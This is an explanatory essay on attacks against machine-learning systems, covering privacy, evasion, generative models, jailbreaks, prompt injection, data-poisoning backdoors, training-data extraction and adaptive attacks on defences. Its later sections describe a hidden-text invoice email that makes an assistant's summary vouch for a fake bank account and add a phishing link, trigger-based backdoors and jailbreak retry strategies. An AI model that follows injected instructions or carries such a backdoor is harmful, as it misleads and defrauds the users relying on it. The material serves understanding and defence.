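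Differential privacy protects the training data. A training method *M* satisfies its basic form if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record and any set *S* of possible results,

P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ *e*^ε · P(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*)

This ε is the privacy parameter and is unrelated to pixels. Developers usually meet the condition, or a slightly looser version of it, by capping each example's influence on every training step and adding noise. The condition limits membership inference. If a record is equally likely to be in or out of the training set, an attacker can guess correctly at most *e*^ε/(1 + *e*^ε) of the time, which is 52% for an ε of 0.1 and 73% for an ε of 1. The noise lowers accuracy, so organisations often choose much larger values. Vassilev and colleagues give 19.61 for the 2020 US census, which was a release of statistics, not a trained model. At that value, the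 formula allows an attacker to be right almost always. Actual leakage may be far lower, because the formula covers the worst case. Vassilev and colleagues recommend measuring it by planting artificial records and trying to detect them.

Differential privacy limits what a model's parameters reveal about any one training record, but it doesn't stop an attacker from extracting the model. The four queries that recovered the toy filter's weights would work equally well if its developer had trained it with an ε of 0.1. A service can slow extraction by limiting the number of queries or reporting its probabilities less precisely, but a patient attacker can get around both measures.

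*Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the field is failing to make progress and treats this record as a warning. Resisting small pixel changes was supposed to be the easy problem, because everyone agreed on what counted as a successful attack, the attacker could change the pixels only within a fixed limit, and a computer could search for the worst case. After a decade it remains largely unsolved. Much of the field has now moved to language models, where "harmful output" has no formal definition, the attacker may write anything, and providers change their products without notice. The paper argues that these problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate, so researchers could spend another decade without knowing whether defences had improved.

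They also set out replies to their argument, including that the field has finally turned from toy problems to real ones and that newer models are visibly harder to attack. They accept that the second may be true of typical attacks but see little improvement against the worst ones. For predictive models, the numbers support a milder pessimism. The best CIFAR-10 result rose from about 71% to 75% within roughly a year, but this required a lot of computing, and the 2026 comparison includes no newer model.

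### Laboratory attacks and real ones

Real attackers have no reason to keep their changes within 8/255, and the documented cases suggest that few use gradients. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking company ID.me recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool the checks it ran for US state benefit agencies. People wore masks or held up photographs and videos of someone else. Federal prosecutors said a New Jersey man later used wigs to get fake driving licences past the company's face recognition, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

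Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues studied a commercial detector of phishing pages. Among 4,600 pages that it had marked as uncertain, they found 100 where someone had evidently tried to evade it by cropping, masking or blurring images, none of which required mathematics. The sample would miss the most effective attacks, because the detector would have classified those pages as harmless with high confidence. ID.me's figure likewise includes only the attempts that the company noticed.

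Real poisoning attacks have been similarly crude. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails in several campaigns to change what Gmail's filter had learned, so that it would let later malicious mail through. Attackers also caused VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, to misclassify a ransomware family by submitting many slightly different samples of it to a sharing platform. Both services kept learning from material that outsiders supplied. Attackers who can't supply such material would have to reach the training data some other way, which is probably why Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult outside the laboratory.

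Laboratory results are therefore a poor guide to how often attacks happen, though they are more useful for judging what a determined attacker could do. A firm with a spam filter is likely to face padded text and altered images long before a gradient-based attack.

### What a wrong estimate can do

A successful privacy attack does its harm as soon as the information leaks. Evasion and poisoning only make the model's estimate wrong, and the damage depends on how the organisation uses that estimate. If the invoice email reaches the inbox, someone still has to read it and pay. In the two examples in NIST's draft outline, a false reading from a pump's sensor would trigger a needless repair or hide the need for one, and a doctored CV would get an applicant past the first screening, usually to an interview with a person.

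The harm is greater when software acts on a prediction immediately and a mistake is hard to undo. Suppose a bank's software freezes any account that its fraud model scores above a threshold. Without access to the bank's computers or control of the account, an attacker could send a rival business a string of payments that look like money laundering. The business might then lose access to its money on the day wages are due. If the score went to an analyst first, the attack might only take up an hour of the analyst's time.

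Driver assistance leaves even less time for correction. Vassilev and colleagues mention cases of altered images causing autonomous vehicles to swerve into oncoming lanes. Whether or not such a car counts as an agent, its estimate of the lane's position directly controls the steering, and a driver may have a second or two to notice an error. If a highway authority used the same model to survey worn road markings from recorded video, the same error would put a wrong entry in a maintenance list.

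## What generative models are and how they differ from predictive ones

The toy spam filter can classify an email but can't write one, because it estimates *p*(*y*|*x*), the probability of a label given an email, and doesn't learn which emails are likely to exist. A generative model learns *p*(*x*), the probability distribution of the data. For email, *x* is the whole text, and *p*(*x*) should be much higher for an ordinary meeting request than for the same words in random order. Software can draw samples from this distribution, and most of them will be new texts that resemble the training data. Given a prompt, the software samples from *p*(*x*|prompt), the distribution of texts that could follow that prompt.

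No model could store a separate probability for every possible text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ different sequences of just 20 tokens. Language models avoid this problem with the chain rule of probability, which splits the probability of a text into one factor per token:

*p*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = *p*(*x*₁) · *p*(*x*₂|*x*₁) · *p*(*x*₃|*x*₁, *x*₂) ⋯ *p*(*x*ₙ|*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁)

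The rule is exact, and the model only has to estimate the probability of each possible next token given everything before it.

### Sampling a sentence

Suppose the firm's assistant is summarising the hostile invoice email and has written "The supplier asks for". The model returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software lays these probabilities end to end as intervals between 0 and 1, draws a random number in that range, and picks the token whose interval contains it. It then adds that token to the text and calls the model again. The numbers below are invented.

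| Text so far | Probabilities for the next token | Random number | Token added |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier asks for | "payment" 0.60, "confirmation" 0.25, "a" 0.10, all others 0.05 | 0.71 | "confirmation" |
| … confirmation | "of" 0.85, "that" 0.10, all others 0.05 | 0.32 | "of" |
| … confirmation of | "payment" 0.50, "receipt" 0.30, "the" 0.10, all others 0.10 | 0.44 | "payment" |
| … confirmation of payment | full stop 0.70, "by" 0.20, all others 0.10 | 0.15 | full stop |

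The probability of this exact continuation is 0.25 × 0.85 × 0.50 × 0.70, or about 0.07. If the first random number had been below 0.60, the summary would have begun "The supplier asks for payment", and the employee might have reacted differently to the same email.

Developers can make the choice less random. The University of Washington lecture slides *Large Language Models* compare several ways of continuing the opening "The city of Paris is". Always taking the most probable token gives "the capital of France". Sampling from the full distribution can give "accordion Tuesday gravel", because the thousands of unlikely tokens have a fair combined chance of being picked. Nucleus sampling draws only from the most probable tokens, up to a chosen total probability such as 0.9, and gives a sensible sentence that can still vary.

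Another setting, the temperature *T*, changes the probabilities themselves. The model first computes a raw score *s*(*w*) for each token *w*, and the software converts the scores with

*p*(*w*) = *e*^(*s*(*w*)/*T*) / Σ *e*^(*s*(*w*′)/*T*)

where the sum runs over all tokens *w*′. If the first row of the table used a temperature of 1, lowering it to 0.5 would raise "payment" from 0.60 to about 0.83 and cut "confirmation" from 0.25 to about 0.14. Like the spam filter's threshold, the temperature is a setting of the system, and changing it leaves the model's parameters alone.

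### Why a next-token predictor isn't "predictive AI"

Each row of that table is a classification. The input is the text so far, the classes are the tokens, and the output is a probability for each class. Developers train language models with the same log loss used for the spam filter. If the next word of a training text is "confirmation" and the model gives it a probability of 0.25, the loss is 1.39. So the name "predictive AI" would seem to fit language models.

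The confusion clears up once the training objective, the statistical type of the model and the use of its output are kept apart.

The training objective is the quantity that the training algorithm improves. For a language model, this is the accuracy of its next-token predictions, and many other generative models also learn by predicting something. A model's training objective therefore doesn't determine whether it is predictive or generative.

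In statistics, a discriminative model represents only *p*(*y*|*x*), the probability of a label *y* given an input *x*, or just the boundary between classes. A generative model represents the distribution of inputs, *p*(*x*), or the joint distribution of inputs and labels, *p*(*x*, *y*). A language model is generative because its next-token probabilities multiply to give the probability of a whole text, which defines a distribution over texts that software can sample from.

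Use means what people or software do with the output. An employee reads a summary, for example, while a mail server compares a spam score with a threshold. NIST's categories mainly follow use, and its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* describes each one by its purpose.

| System | What training improves | Statistical type | Use of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression filter | Estimate of the label | Discriminative | Predictive |
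| Naive Bayes filter | Estimate of word frequencies in each class | Generative | Predictive |
| Language model writing a summary | Estimate of the next token | Generative | Generative |
| Language model answering "spam" or "not spam" | Estimate of the next token | Generative | Predictive |

Vassilev and colleagues note that most predictive systems use discriminative models, so the statistical type and the use usually match. The second and fourth rows are exceptions.

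### Naive Bayes, a generative model that classifies

A naive Bayes filter learns by counting. Suppose 40% of a firm's training mail is spam, and the word "invoice" appears in 30% of the spam and 5% of the other mail. Out of 1,000 emails, 120 of the 400 spam messages contain the word, as do 30 of the 600 legitimate ones. An email with "invoice" in it is therefore spam in 120 cases out of 150. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

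*p*(spam|"invoice") = (0.4 × 0.30) / (0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.05) = 0.80

With several words, the filter multiplies their probabilities as if words occurred independently within each class, which is the "naive" assumption. If "overdue" appears in 20% of spam and 4% of other mail, an email with both words gets a spam probability of 0.95. But the two words often occur together, so the filter counts much of the same evidence twice and becomes too confident.

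Because the filter has learned *p*(*y*) and *p*(*x*|*y*), software can also use it to generate new examples. The software picks "spam" with probability 0.4, then goes through the vocabulary, including "invoice" with probability 0.30, "overdue" with probability 0.20, and so on. The result is a jumble of words rather than a readable email, but it is a new sample from the learned distribution. Logistic regression cannot do this. The naive Bayes spam filter that Sahami and colleagues built in 1998 was therefore a generative model, although products were not sold as "generative AI" until much later.

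*Classifying with Regression*, a set of lecture slides from Wellesley College, explains the difference with photographs of cats and dogs. A generative classifier builds one model of what cat pictures contain and another for dog pictures, then checks which fits a new picture better. A discriminative classifier needs only a feature that separates the two. If all the dogs in the training pictures wear collars, it may learn to check only for collars.

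The two kinds of model can still have the same form. In the naive Bayes filter, "invoice" is six times as common in spam as in other mail, so its presence adds the natural logarithm of 6, about 1.8, to the log-odds that a message is spam. This number is a weight like those in the toy filter. But naive Bayes gets its weights by counting words in each class separately, while logistic regression adjusts all its weights together to reduce the loss on the labels. *Using the Naive Bayes as a discriminative classifier* (2020) shows that logistic regression can be treated as a special case of naive Bayes used discriminatively, and concludes that the usual definitions of "generative" and "discriminative" overlap.

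### Which kind classifies better

The statistician Vladimir Vapnik advised solving a classification problem directly, never by first solving a more general one. Learning the whole distribution of emails just to sort them breaks that rule. In 2001 most researchers agreed with him that discriminative classifiers were almost always preferable.

Ng and Jordan (2001) tested this view in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* by comparing logistic regression with naive Bayes. Given unlimited data, logistic regression should do at least as well, because both methods draw a linear boundary and logistic regression approaches the best one, while naive Bayes approaches the one its independence assumption implies. But naive Bayes can get close to its final error rate with far fewer examples. Under certain conditions, such as most features carrying some information about the label, the number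 of examples it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of features. For logistic regression, it grows in proportion to the number of features. Going from a thousand features to a million would then double the number of examples needed for naive Bayes and multiply it by a thousand for logistic regression.

They then ran both methods on 15 public datasets, averaging over 1,000 random splits of each into training and test data. The results largely matched the theory. Naive Bayes tended to lead when training examples were scarce, but logistic regression tended to catch up or overtake it as the number of examples grew. In a few cases logistic regression never caught up, mostly on small datasets where there were no more examples to add.

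Later work has qualified this result. *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (2023) argues that the proof assumes training can directly minimise the number of mistakes. This is impractical, so developers minimise a smoother measure, such as the log loss. In *Generative or Discriminative?*, Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on nine text datasets using transformers, the type of network behind current language models. With the smallest networks, only the discriminative classifier kept improving as data grew, and the generative ones had no advantage at any dataset size. With 12-layer networks, the generative models did best when examples were scarce, as in the 2001 result. When examples were plentiful, a model trained to fill in hidden words did best, a type Kasa and colleagues class as "pseudo-generative".

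Vapnik's advice therefore holds up less well for large networks than for small ones. But Kasa and colleagues trained every model from scratch and didn't test prompting, so their results don't show how well a ready-made language model would sort mail.

### A language model as a spam filter

A developer can use a generative language model for prediction, for example as a spam filter, by putting the email in the context, followed by "Is this message spam? Answer 'spam' or 'not spam'." The software can then read the probabilities for the next token instead of sampling an answer. Suppose they are 0.54 for "spam" and 0.06 for "not", with the rest going to other openings such as "This". If the software ignores those other openings, the estimated probability of spam is 0.54/0.60, or 0.90. The mail server then compares 0.90 with its threshold, as it did with the toy filter's score.

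Another method is closer to naive Bayes. The developer trains the model on emails that each begin with their label. To classify a new email, the software puts "spam" in front of it and multiplies the next-token probabilities to get *p*(email|spam), then does the same for "not spam". It weights each result by how common that label is and picks the label with the larger result. Unlike naive Bayes, this method doesn't assume that words are independent given the label, since each word's probability depends on all the words before it, but the model has to run once per label.

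Either way, the 0.90 needs checking before anyone uses it to set a threshold, because a model can rank messages well and still give misleading probabilities. In the experiments by Kasa and colleagues, larger models' probabilities were no more reliable than those of smaller models, and sometimes less so.

The choice of model also affects what an attacker can try. Padding the email with office words might work on any of these filters. Naive Bayes would treat a sentence telling the reader to answer "not spam" as just a few more words, but a language model might follow it, an attack called prompt injection. A firm that replaces its old filter with a language model still has a predictive system, but that system is now open to an attack on generative models.

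### From letter tables to ChatGPT

People sampled text from learned probabilities by hand before electronic computers did. Claude Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, treated a source of text as a random process that picks each symbol with probabilities depending on the symbols before it. To imitate English using the right frequencies of letter pairs, he opened a book at random and noted a letter, opened it at another page, read until he met that letter again, and wrote down the letter that followed. The results were gibberish, but using pairs of words gave stretches such as "attack on an English writer that the character of this". He went no further because the labour became enormous.

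Shannon had used next-symbol probabilities to produce text in 1948. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), he used them to measure how predictable English is, by having people guess a text one letter at a time. One person got 89 of 129 letters and spaces right at the first attempt. Longer contexts helped a great deal. With no preceding text, always guessing a space is right about 18% of the time, but a person who had seen the previous 100 letters was right 80 times out of 100. From such results, Shannon estimated that ordinary English carries roughly one bit of uncertainty per letter, the same as a coin toss.

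Counting stops working as contexts get longer, because most long sequences of words never occur in the training text. Researchers needed models that could generalise to sequences not in that text, and eventually used neural networks to do this.

David Ackley, Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski described an early generative network, the Boltzmann machine, in 1985. Its units are on or off, and its parameters give every pattern of units an energy *E*. The probability of a pattern is proportional to *e*^−*E*, so training lowers the energy of patterns that resemble the data. Calculating the actual probability requires dividing *e*^−*E* by its sum over all possible patterns, and 100 units have about 10³⁰ of them. Approximating that sum made training very slow.

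Two methods from 2013 and 2014 avoided the sum. In the variational autoencoder, by Diederik Kingma and Max Welling, one network compresses each image into a short list of numbers and another reconstructs the image from it. Training keeps these lists close to a simple random distribution, so feeding fresh random numbers to the second network produces a new image. The generative adversarial network, by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, instead trains two networks against each other. A generator turns random numbers into images, a classifier tries to tell them from real photographs, and training improves each network using the other's mistakes. The classifier is a predictive model that developers usually discard after training. The generator produces samples without computing *p*(*x*), so a generative model doesn't necessarily provide a probability to inspect.

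Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues introduced diffusion models in 2015. In training, noise is added to images in small steps and a network learns to remove it. The trained network makes a new image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. In 2020 Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel obtained high-quality pictures by training the network to predict the added noise, and by 2022 public image generators such as Stable Diffusion used the method.

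For text, the main advance was the transformer, which Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google presented in 2017 for machine translation. Its central operation, attention, updates the network's representation of each token with a weighted mix of information from other tokens, and computes the weights from the text. The token the model generates after "The supplier asks for" can therefore depend directly on a sum of money mentioned three pages earlier. Earlier networks had to process a text one token at a time, but a transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once, which made it practical to train on far more data.

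OpenAI applied the design to next-token prediction in a series of models called GPT. GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and could attempt many tasks from a few examples in the prompt, with no further training. A developer who wanted a sentiment classifier could describe the task in the prompt. In 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chat interface to a later model in the series, and the term "generative AI" came into common use.

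Many current models are multimodal, meaning they handle images or sound as well as text. A common approach is to cut a picture into small patches and convert each into a list of numbers that the transformer processes alongside the text tokens. Some products instead combine separate models, such as a language model that writes a prompt for a diffusion model.

### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

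Pre-training produces a model that continues text. The developer needs no human labels at this stage because the right answer at each position is the next token. This is called self-supervised learning, and it allows training on a large part of the public web, though the model also picks up whatever the web contains. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to the texts in the collection, and some become probable enough that the model can later reproduce them word for word, which is what attackers rely on to extract training data.

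A pre-trained model isn't yet very useful as an assistant. Given the prompt "Who sent this invoice?", it might continue with a list of further questions, since many web pages contain such lists. Instruction tuning is further training that makes a helpful answer the likely continuation. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. Its developers first fine-tuned the pre-trained model on a small, high-quality set of requests with ideal answers. They then had people compare alternative answers and trained a second model, the reward model, to estimate which answer people would prefer. Finally, they adjusted the language model to write answers that the reward model scored highly. This last part is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The reward model is a predictive model, and errors in its estimates can affect the assistant's behaviour.

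Developers use the same methods to make a model refuse harmful requests. These methods change the model's probabilities so that a refusal becomes very likely after a request for malware. The probabilities also depend on how the request is worded, and jailbreaks exploit the fact that a refusal may be less likely with different wording.

Retrieval supplies information that the parameters lack, such as yesterday's mail or a firm's internal documents. In retrieval-augmented generation, the software searches a collection for passages relevant to the user's request and adds them to the context. The firm's assistant might fetch earlier letters from the supplier so that the summary can mention that the bank details have changed. The firm can update the collection without retraining the model. However, anyone who can add a document to the collection can get text into the model's context.

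Developers call the product maker's standing instructions the system prompt. The model receives the system prompt, the employee's request, the retrieved letters and the hostile email as one sequence of tokens. Vassilev and colleagues trace many security problems in language-model applications to this lack of separate channels for instructions and data. They compare it to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers can mark where each part begins and train the model to give priority to the system prompt, but the model's response to those marks is also learned and therefore probabilistic. Every token of the summary depends on the whole sequence, including the hostile email.

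## How generative models are attacked and misused

A generative model can output something that is harmful in itself, such as a convincing scam letter or working malware, whereas a spam filter can at worst output the wrong number. NIST therefore includes misuse enablement as a fourth attacker goal. The attacker is often a paying customer who logs in with a valid password and steals nothing, so access controls designed to keep strangers out don't prevent the misuse.

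Vassilev and colleagues define this goal by the restriction the attacker gets around rather than the harm that follows. Suppose the sender of the hostile invoice email had a chatbot write it. That is misuse in the everyday sense, but NIST counts it as an attack only if the sender got around a restriction set by the provider, such as training the model to refuse such requests. This definition is practical because the same methods tend to work whatever output is forbidden, so NIST can classify the methods without deciding what each provider should forbid.

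### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a model's restrictions. Training makes a refusal likely but not certain, and Vassilev and colleagues give two reasons why it can fail. First, safety training covers fewer kinds of text than pre-training, so a model may be able to answer a request that resembles none of the examples it learned to refuse. Second, developers train the same model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them, and a request can make these two aims conflict.

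Even a model that rarely fails to refuse harmful requests is vulnerable if an attacker can keep trying. Suppose it refuses a certain request 99.9% of the time and each attempt is independent. The chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A provider that hosts the model can monitor requests and close accounts that send many suspicious ones. But if the provider publishes the parameters, anyone who downloads them can experiment unobserved, or fine-tune the model until it stops refusing. Jailbreaks that work on a downloaded model often work on hosted ones too.

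Many providers add a classifier that checks requests before they reach the model, or answers before they reach the user. This classifier is a predictive model, so an attacker can try to evade it too. It may also fail on the same inputs as the model it protects.

### Instructions and data in one context

In a jailbreak, a user tries to get around the provider's restrictions, whereas in a prompt injection, untrusted text overrides the instructions of the application's developer or user.

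In September 2022, Riley Goodside asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French. The sentence was an order to ignore the translation task and output a taunt, and GPT-3 output the taunt, even when Goodside added a long warning that the text might contain such tricks. A day later the programmer Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection" for the attack. He pointed out that companies were already building products in the same way, by joining their own instructions to whatever text a customer supplied. That same week, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. Twitter users soon got it to reveal its instructions and threaten to overthrow the president.

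The firm's email assistant works much like Goodside's translator. Its instructions and the email reach the model as one sequence of tokens, so an instruction inside the email changes the next-token probabilities through the same calculation as one from the product's maker. Nothing in that calculation limits the email to supplying facts, although an employee who reads the result under the heading "Summary" assumes that it did only that. Suppose the model is summarising an honest invoice email, has written "The supplier", and gives "asks" a probability of 0.80 and "has" a probability of 0.10. If the email also contained a sentence about what any summary should say, those probabilities might become 0.15 and 0.75. The model works normally in both cases, so no error message appears.

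### What the summary can do

Goodside and the people who baited the Twitter bot typed their text directly into the system, so their attacks were direct prompt injections. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which attackers leave text where the application will read it, without using the application themselves. The paper demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the web page a user had open. Text on the page that the user couldn't see could change the chatbot's answers. The paper also listed emails, code repositories, images and text that people copy and paste as possible carriers. Indirect injection requires little technical skill and almost no knowledge of the model.

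The sender of the invoice email could add a line in white letters on a white background. An employee who opens the message would see an ordinary note from a supplier, but one who asks for a summary might read that the supplier has changed banks and that the finance department has already confirmed the new account. The summary might also include a "view the invoice" link to a copy of the firm's login page. The sender can't see the summary, but can buy the same assistant and test different wordings in their own mailbox.

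The employee still has to make the payment or type in a password, which limits the damage the assistant can do, whereas a mail agent that reads the same line may act on it through its tools. However, the summary removes clues that a person could notice in the original email, such as an odd sender address or clumsy wording, and it comes from software that the firm supplied. People most want summaries of emails that are long or in a foreign language. Greshake and colleagues expect users to trust such answers too much because of their confident tone, particularly when the source is of this kind.

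An attacker can also make the assistant leave something out, such as a warning from the bank, or stop it from producing any useful summary. Vassilev and colleagues describe a demonstration in which injected text made a chatbot persuade its user to reveal their name, which the chatbot then leaked to the attacker.

If the assistant uses retrieval, the hostile email stays in the mailbox and the software may fetch it weeks later, when the employee asks about the real supplier's bank details. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which one document planted in a retrieval collection was enough to achieve several different aims.

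### Whether prompt injection is like SQL injection

Simon Willison compared prompt injection to SQL injection in his first post on the attack, because in both cases a developer joins trusted commands to untrusted text. NIST later made the same comparison.

Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command with a blank in it, and sends the user's text separately. The database works out what the command does before it fills in the blank, so nothing the user types can become part of the command. Willison hoped that language models might also come to accept instructions and data separately. One of OpenAI's models already had separate fields for them, but people could still inject instructions through the data field. Four days after expressing this hope, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to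 beat SQL injection but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably. By April 2023 he thought a parameterised prompt would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build with the models available then.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now warns against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, its technical director for platforms research, calls the comparison dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect a similar cure. A database handles commands and data differently, so a fix can enforce the difference, but a language model only computes the next token. Training the model to prioritise instructions and marking which text is data are both attempts to add a distinction that the technology lacks. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable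 in the way SQL injection is.

David C prefers to compare prompt injection to a "confused deputy", an old term for a program that an attacker tricks into misusing privileges the attacker doesn't have. For example, a program with access to protected files might overwrite one because an ordinary user gave it that file's name. A programmer can fix this by making the program check the user's own permissions. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because they have no equivalent check inside them. In his example, a recruiter uses a tool to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in one telling the software to approve the application. The developer could block that exact phrase, but the candidate can keep rewording it.

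NIST and the NCSC don't disagree about the mechanism. Vassilev and colleagues say only that prompt injection and SQL injection share a similar flaw, and they advise developers to assume, when designing applications, that prompt injection will sometimes succeed. The comparison helps explain where the problem comes from but is a poor guide to how it will end. David C's claim is a judgement about current models, not a proof, and a future design might separate instructions from data. He still fears that prompt injection will follow the same course as SQL injection, which was known in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, after developers had built databases into most websites without protecting them.

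### Poisoned pre-training data

Attackers can tamper with a generative model's pre-training data, which comes largely from the public web, before anyone uses the model. Some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, for example, and an attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and replace its contents. Attackers can also insert text into Wikipedia, since anyone can edit it.

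Researchers used to measure the threat of data poisoning as a percentage of the training data. Poisoning 0.1% of a 260-billion-token collection would take about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each, and a larger collection would take more. Large models therefore looked safer than small ones, because they train on more data.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption in the largest experiment of its kind at the time. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models, covering every size, were trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest of them saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The other half, all of the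 two smallest sizes, were trained on either half or double that amount per parameter. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. Each poisoned document contained a piece of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to create a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

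The researchers measured the attack's effect by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average log loss per token. A perplexity of 50 means the text is as hard to predict as a series of choices among 50 equally likely tokens. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. For the largest models, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens.

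Smaller experiments also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. One tested a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German. Another fine-tuned a model to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present, and raising the harmless fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

The figure of 250 has several limits. The largest model in the experiment had less than a tenth as many parameters as GPT-3, which dates from 2020. Gibberish is also easy to teach and not very useful to a criminal. If the invoice email contained the trigger, the employee would get a nonsensical summary and probably open the original. The more harmful backdoor, which unlocked forbidden answers, was added through fine-tuning data, which is usually harder for outsiders to reach than the web.

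Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether a backdoor from pre-training survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and they describe earlier evidence on this as inconclusive. In their own language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Their result therefore removes one reason to think large models are safe, which is that clean data dilutes the poison, but it doesn't establish that 250 web pages could compromise a commercial chatbot.

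Defenders can only partly protect against poisoned data. The publisher of a list of web addresses can include a cryptographic hash of each page, a short code that changes if the page does, so that a developer can discard pages that someone has replaced. A hash doesn't help if the page was already malicious when the publisher recorded it. Filters may remove some poisoned text, but finding a few hundred poisoned documents among hundreds of millions is very hard.

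### Getting memorised text out

Generative models can also reproduce text from their pre-training data. A model has memorised a passage if it can reproduce it because the passage was in its training data. Researchers usually test this by giving the model 50 tokens from a training document and checking whether it produces the next 50 exactly. Token probabilities multiply, so a model that gives each correct token a probability of 0.5 would get all 50 right about once in 10¹⁵ attempts, while one that gives each a probability of 0.99 would succeed about 60% of the time. Exact reproduction of a long, distinctive passage is therefore strong evidence of memorisation.

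Reproducing a text is weaker evidence of memorization when the text is short or predictable, or when the prompt gives the answer away. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that some studies have overstated extraction for these reasons. A capable model can repeat a passage from its prompt whether or not the passage was in its training data. The paper recommends also running every test on comparable text from outside the training data, and counting only the difference between the two results.

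*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. Text that occurs many times in the training data is more likely to be memorised.

Commercial products add safeguards against reproducing such text. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested how well these worked in August and September 2025, measuring how much of a book the researchers could recover in long, nearly exact passages. For the first Harry Potter novel, the most they recovered from each model was 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to jailbreak the Claude and GPT models, but not the other two. The researchers warn against ranking the products by these numbers, because they used different settings for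 each.

The Harry Potter result isn't typical either. The team tried eleven books in copyright, mostly ones that an open model had already memorised well, and most attempts recovered 10% or less. The results still matter in court. Judges in two US cases had noted that writers suing AI companies brought no compelling evidence that the models could reproduce their books. A German court held in a case against OpenAI that memorised text inside a model can be an infringing copy, although that ruling was under appeal when the paper appeared.

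These experiments show what a model can reproduce when someone tries to extract its training data. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, measured how often models reproduce training text without such an attempt. They used three open models whose complete training data is public, so they could search it for every passage the models produced. When they prompted the models with the openings of training documents, between 14 and 52 outputs in 10,000 were complete copies of training text at least 50 tokens long. When they used ordinary sentences as prompts, at most 3 in 10,000 were.

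However, in three of the four combinations of model and training collection, the models reproduced about as much training text as they did under attack, and sometimes more, even when given no prompt or only a single common word. Most of it was software licences, code and templates that appear repeatedly on the web. All three were models that only continue text, without the further training that turns a model into an assistant, so commercial chatbots may behave differently.

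An attacker who extracts personal data from a model also has to know whether it is correct. Vassilev and colleagues report that certain models revealed information such as email addresses at rates above 8%, but sometimes attached it to the wrong person.

Text in a model's context is much easier to extract than text in its parameters, because the context contains the full text. In one study that Vassilev and colleagues cite, a few fixed questions recovered more than 60% of system prompts for some combinations of model and dataset. Developers should assume that any customer can read the system prompt, and should keep passwords out of it. They should assume the same about documents that the software retrieves. If any employee can get salary records by asking a firm's assistant, that is a bigger privacy problem than memorisation.

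### Defences against attackers who adapt

Developers have reported attack success rates close to zero for many published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that most of these figures mean little, because the developers tested their defences on fixed collections of old attacks, while a real attacker who fails will look at the defence and try something else.

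A team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind designed attacks against each of 12 defences. Their automated methods generated a prompt, scored the result, and used the score to improve the next attempt. They also held an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break some of the defences by hand.

| Type of defence | What it does | Success of adaptive attacks |
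|---|---|---|
| Added instructions (3 defences) | Restates the task, marks which text to trust, or adds a protective prompt | Above 95% |
| Training on known attacks (3) | Teaches the model to resist earlier examples | 96% to 100% |
| Separate detector (4) | Classifies text as safe or suspicious | Above 90% for three, 71% for the fourth |
| Hidden check (2) | Runs a secret test for signs of injected instructions | 76% for one, or 95% if the attacker knew its design; the other failed every time |

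Two of the defences in the first row had allowed as few as 1% of attacks to succeed in the older kind of test. Combining several detectors didn't solve the problem. People were also better attackers than software. On a selected set of tasks, the best automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human competitors as a group succeeded in all of them. With image classifiers, by contrast, simple programs find attacks far better than people can.

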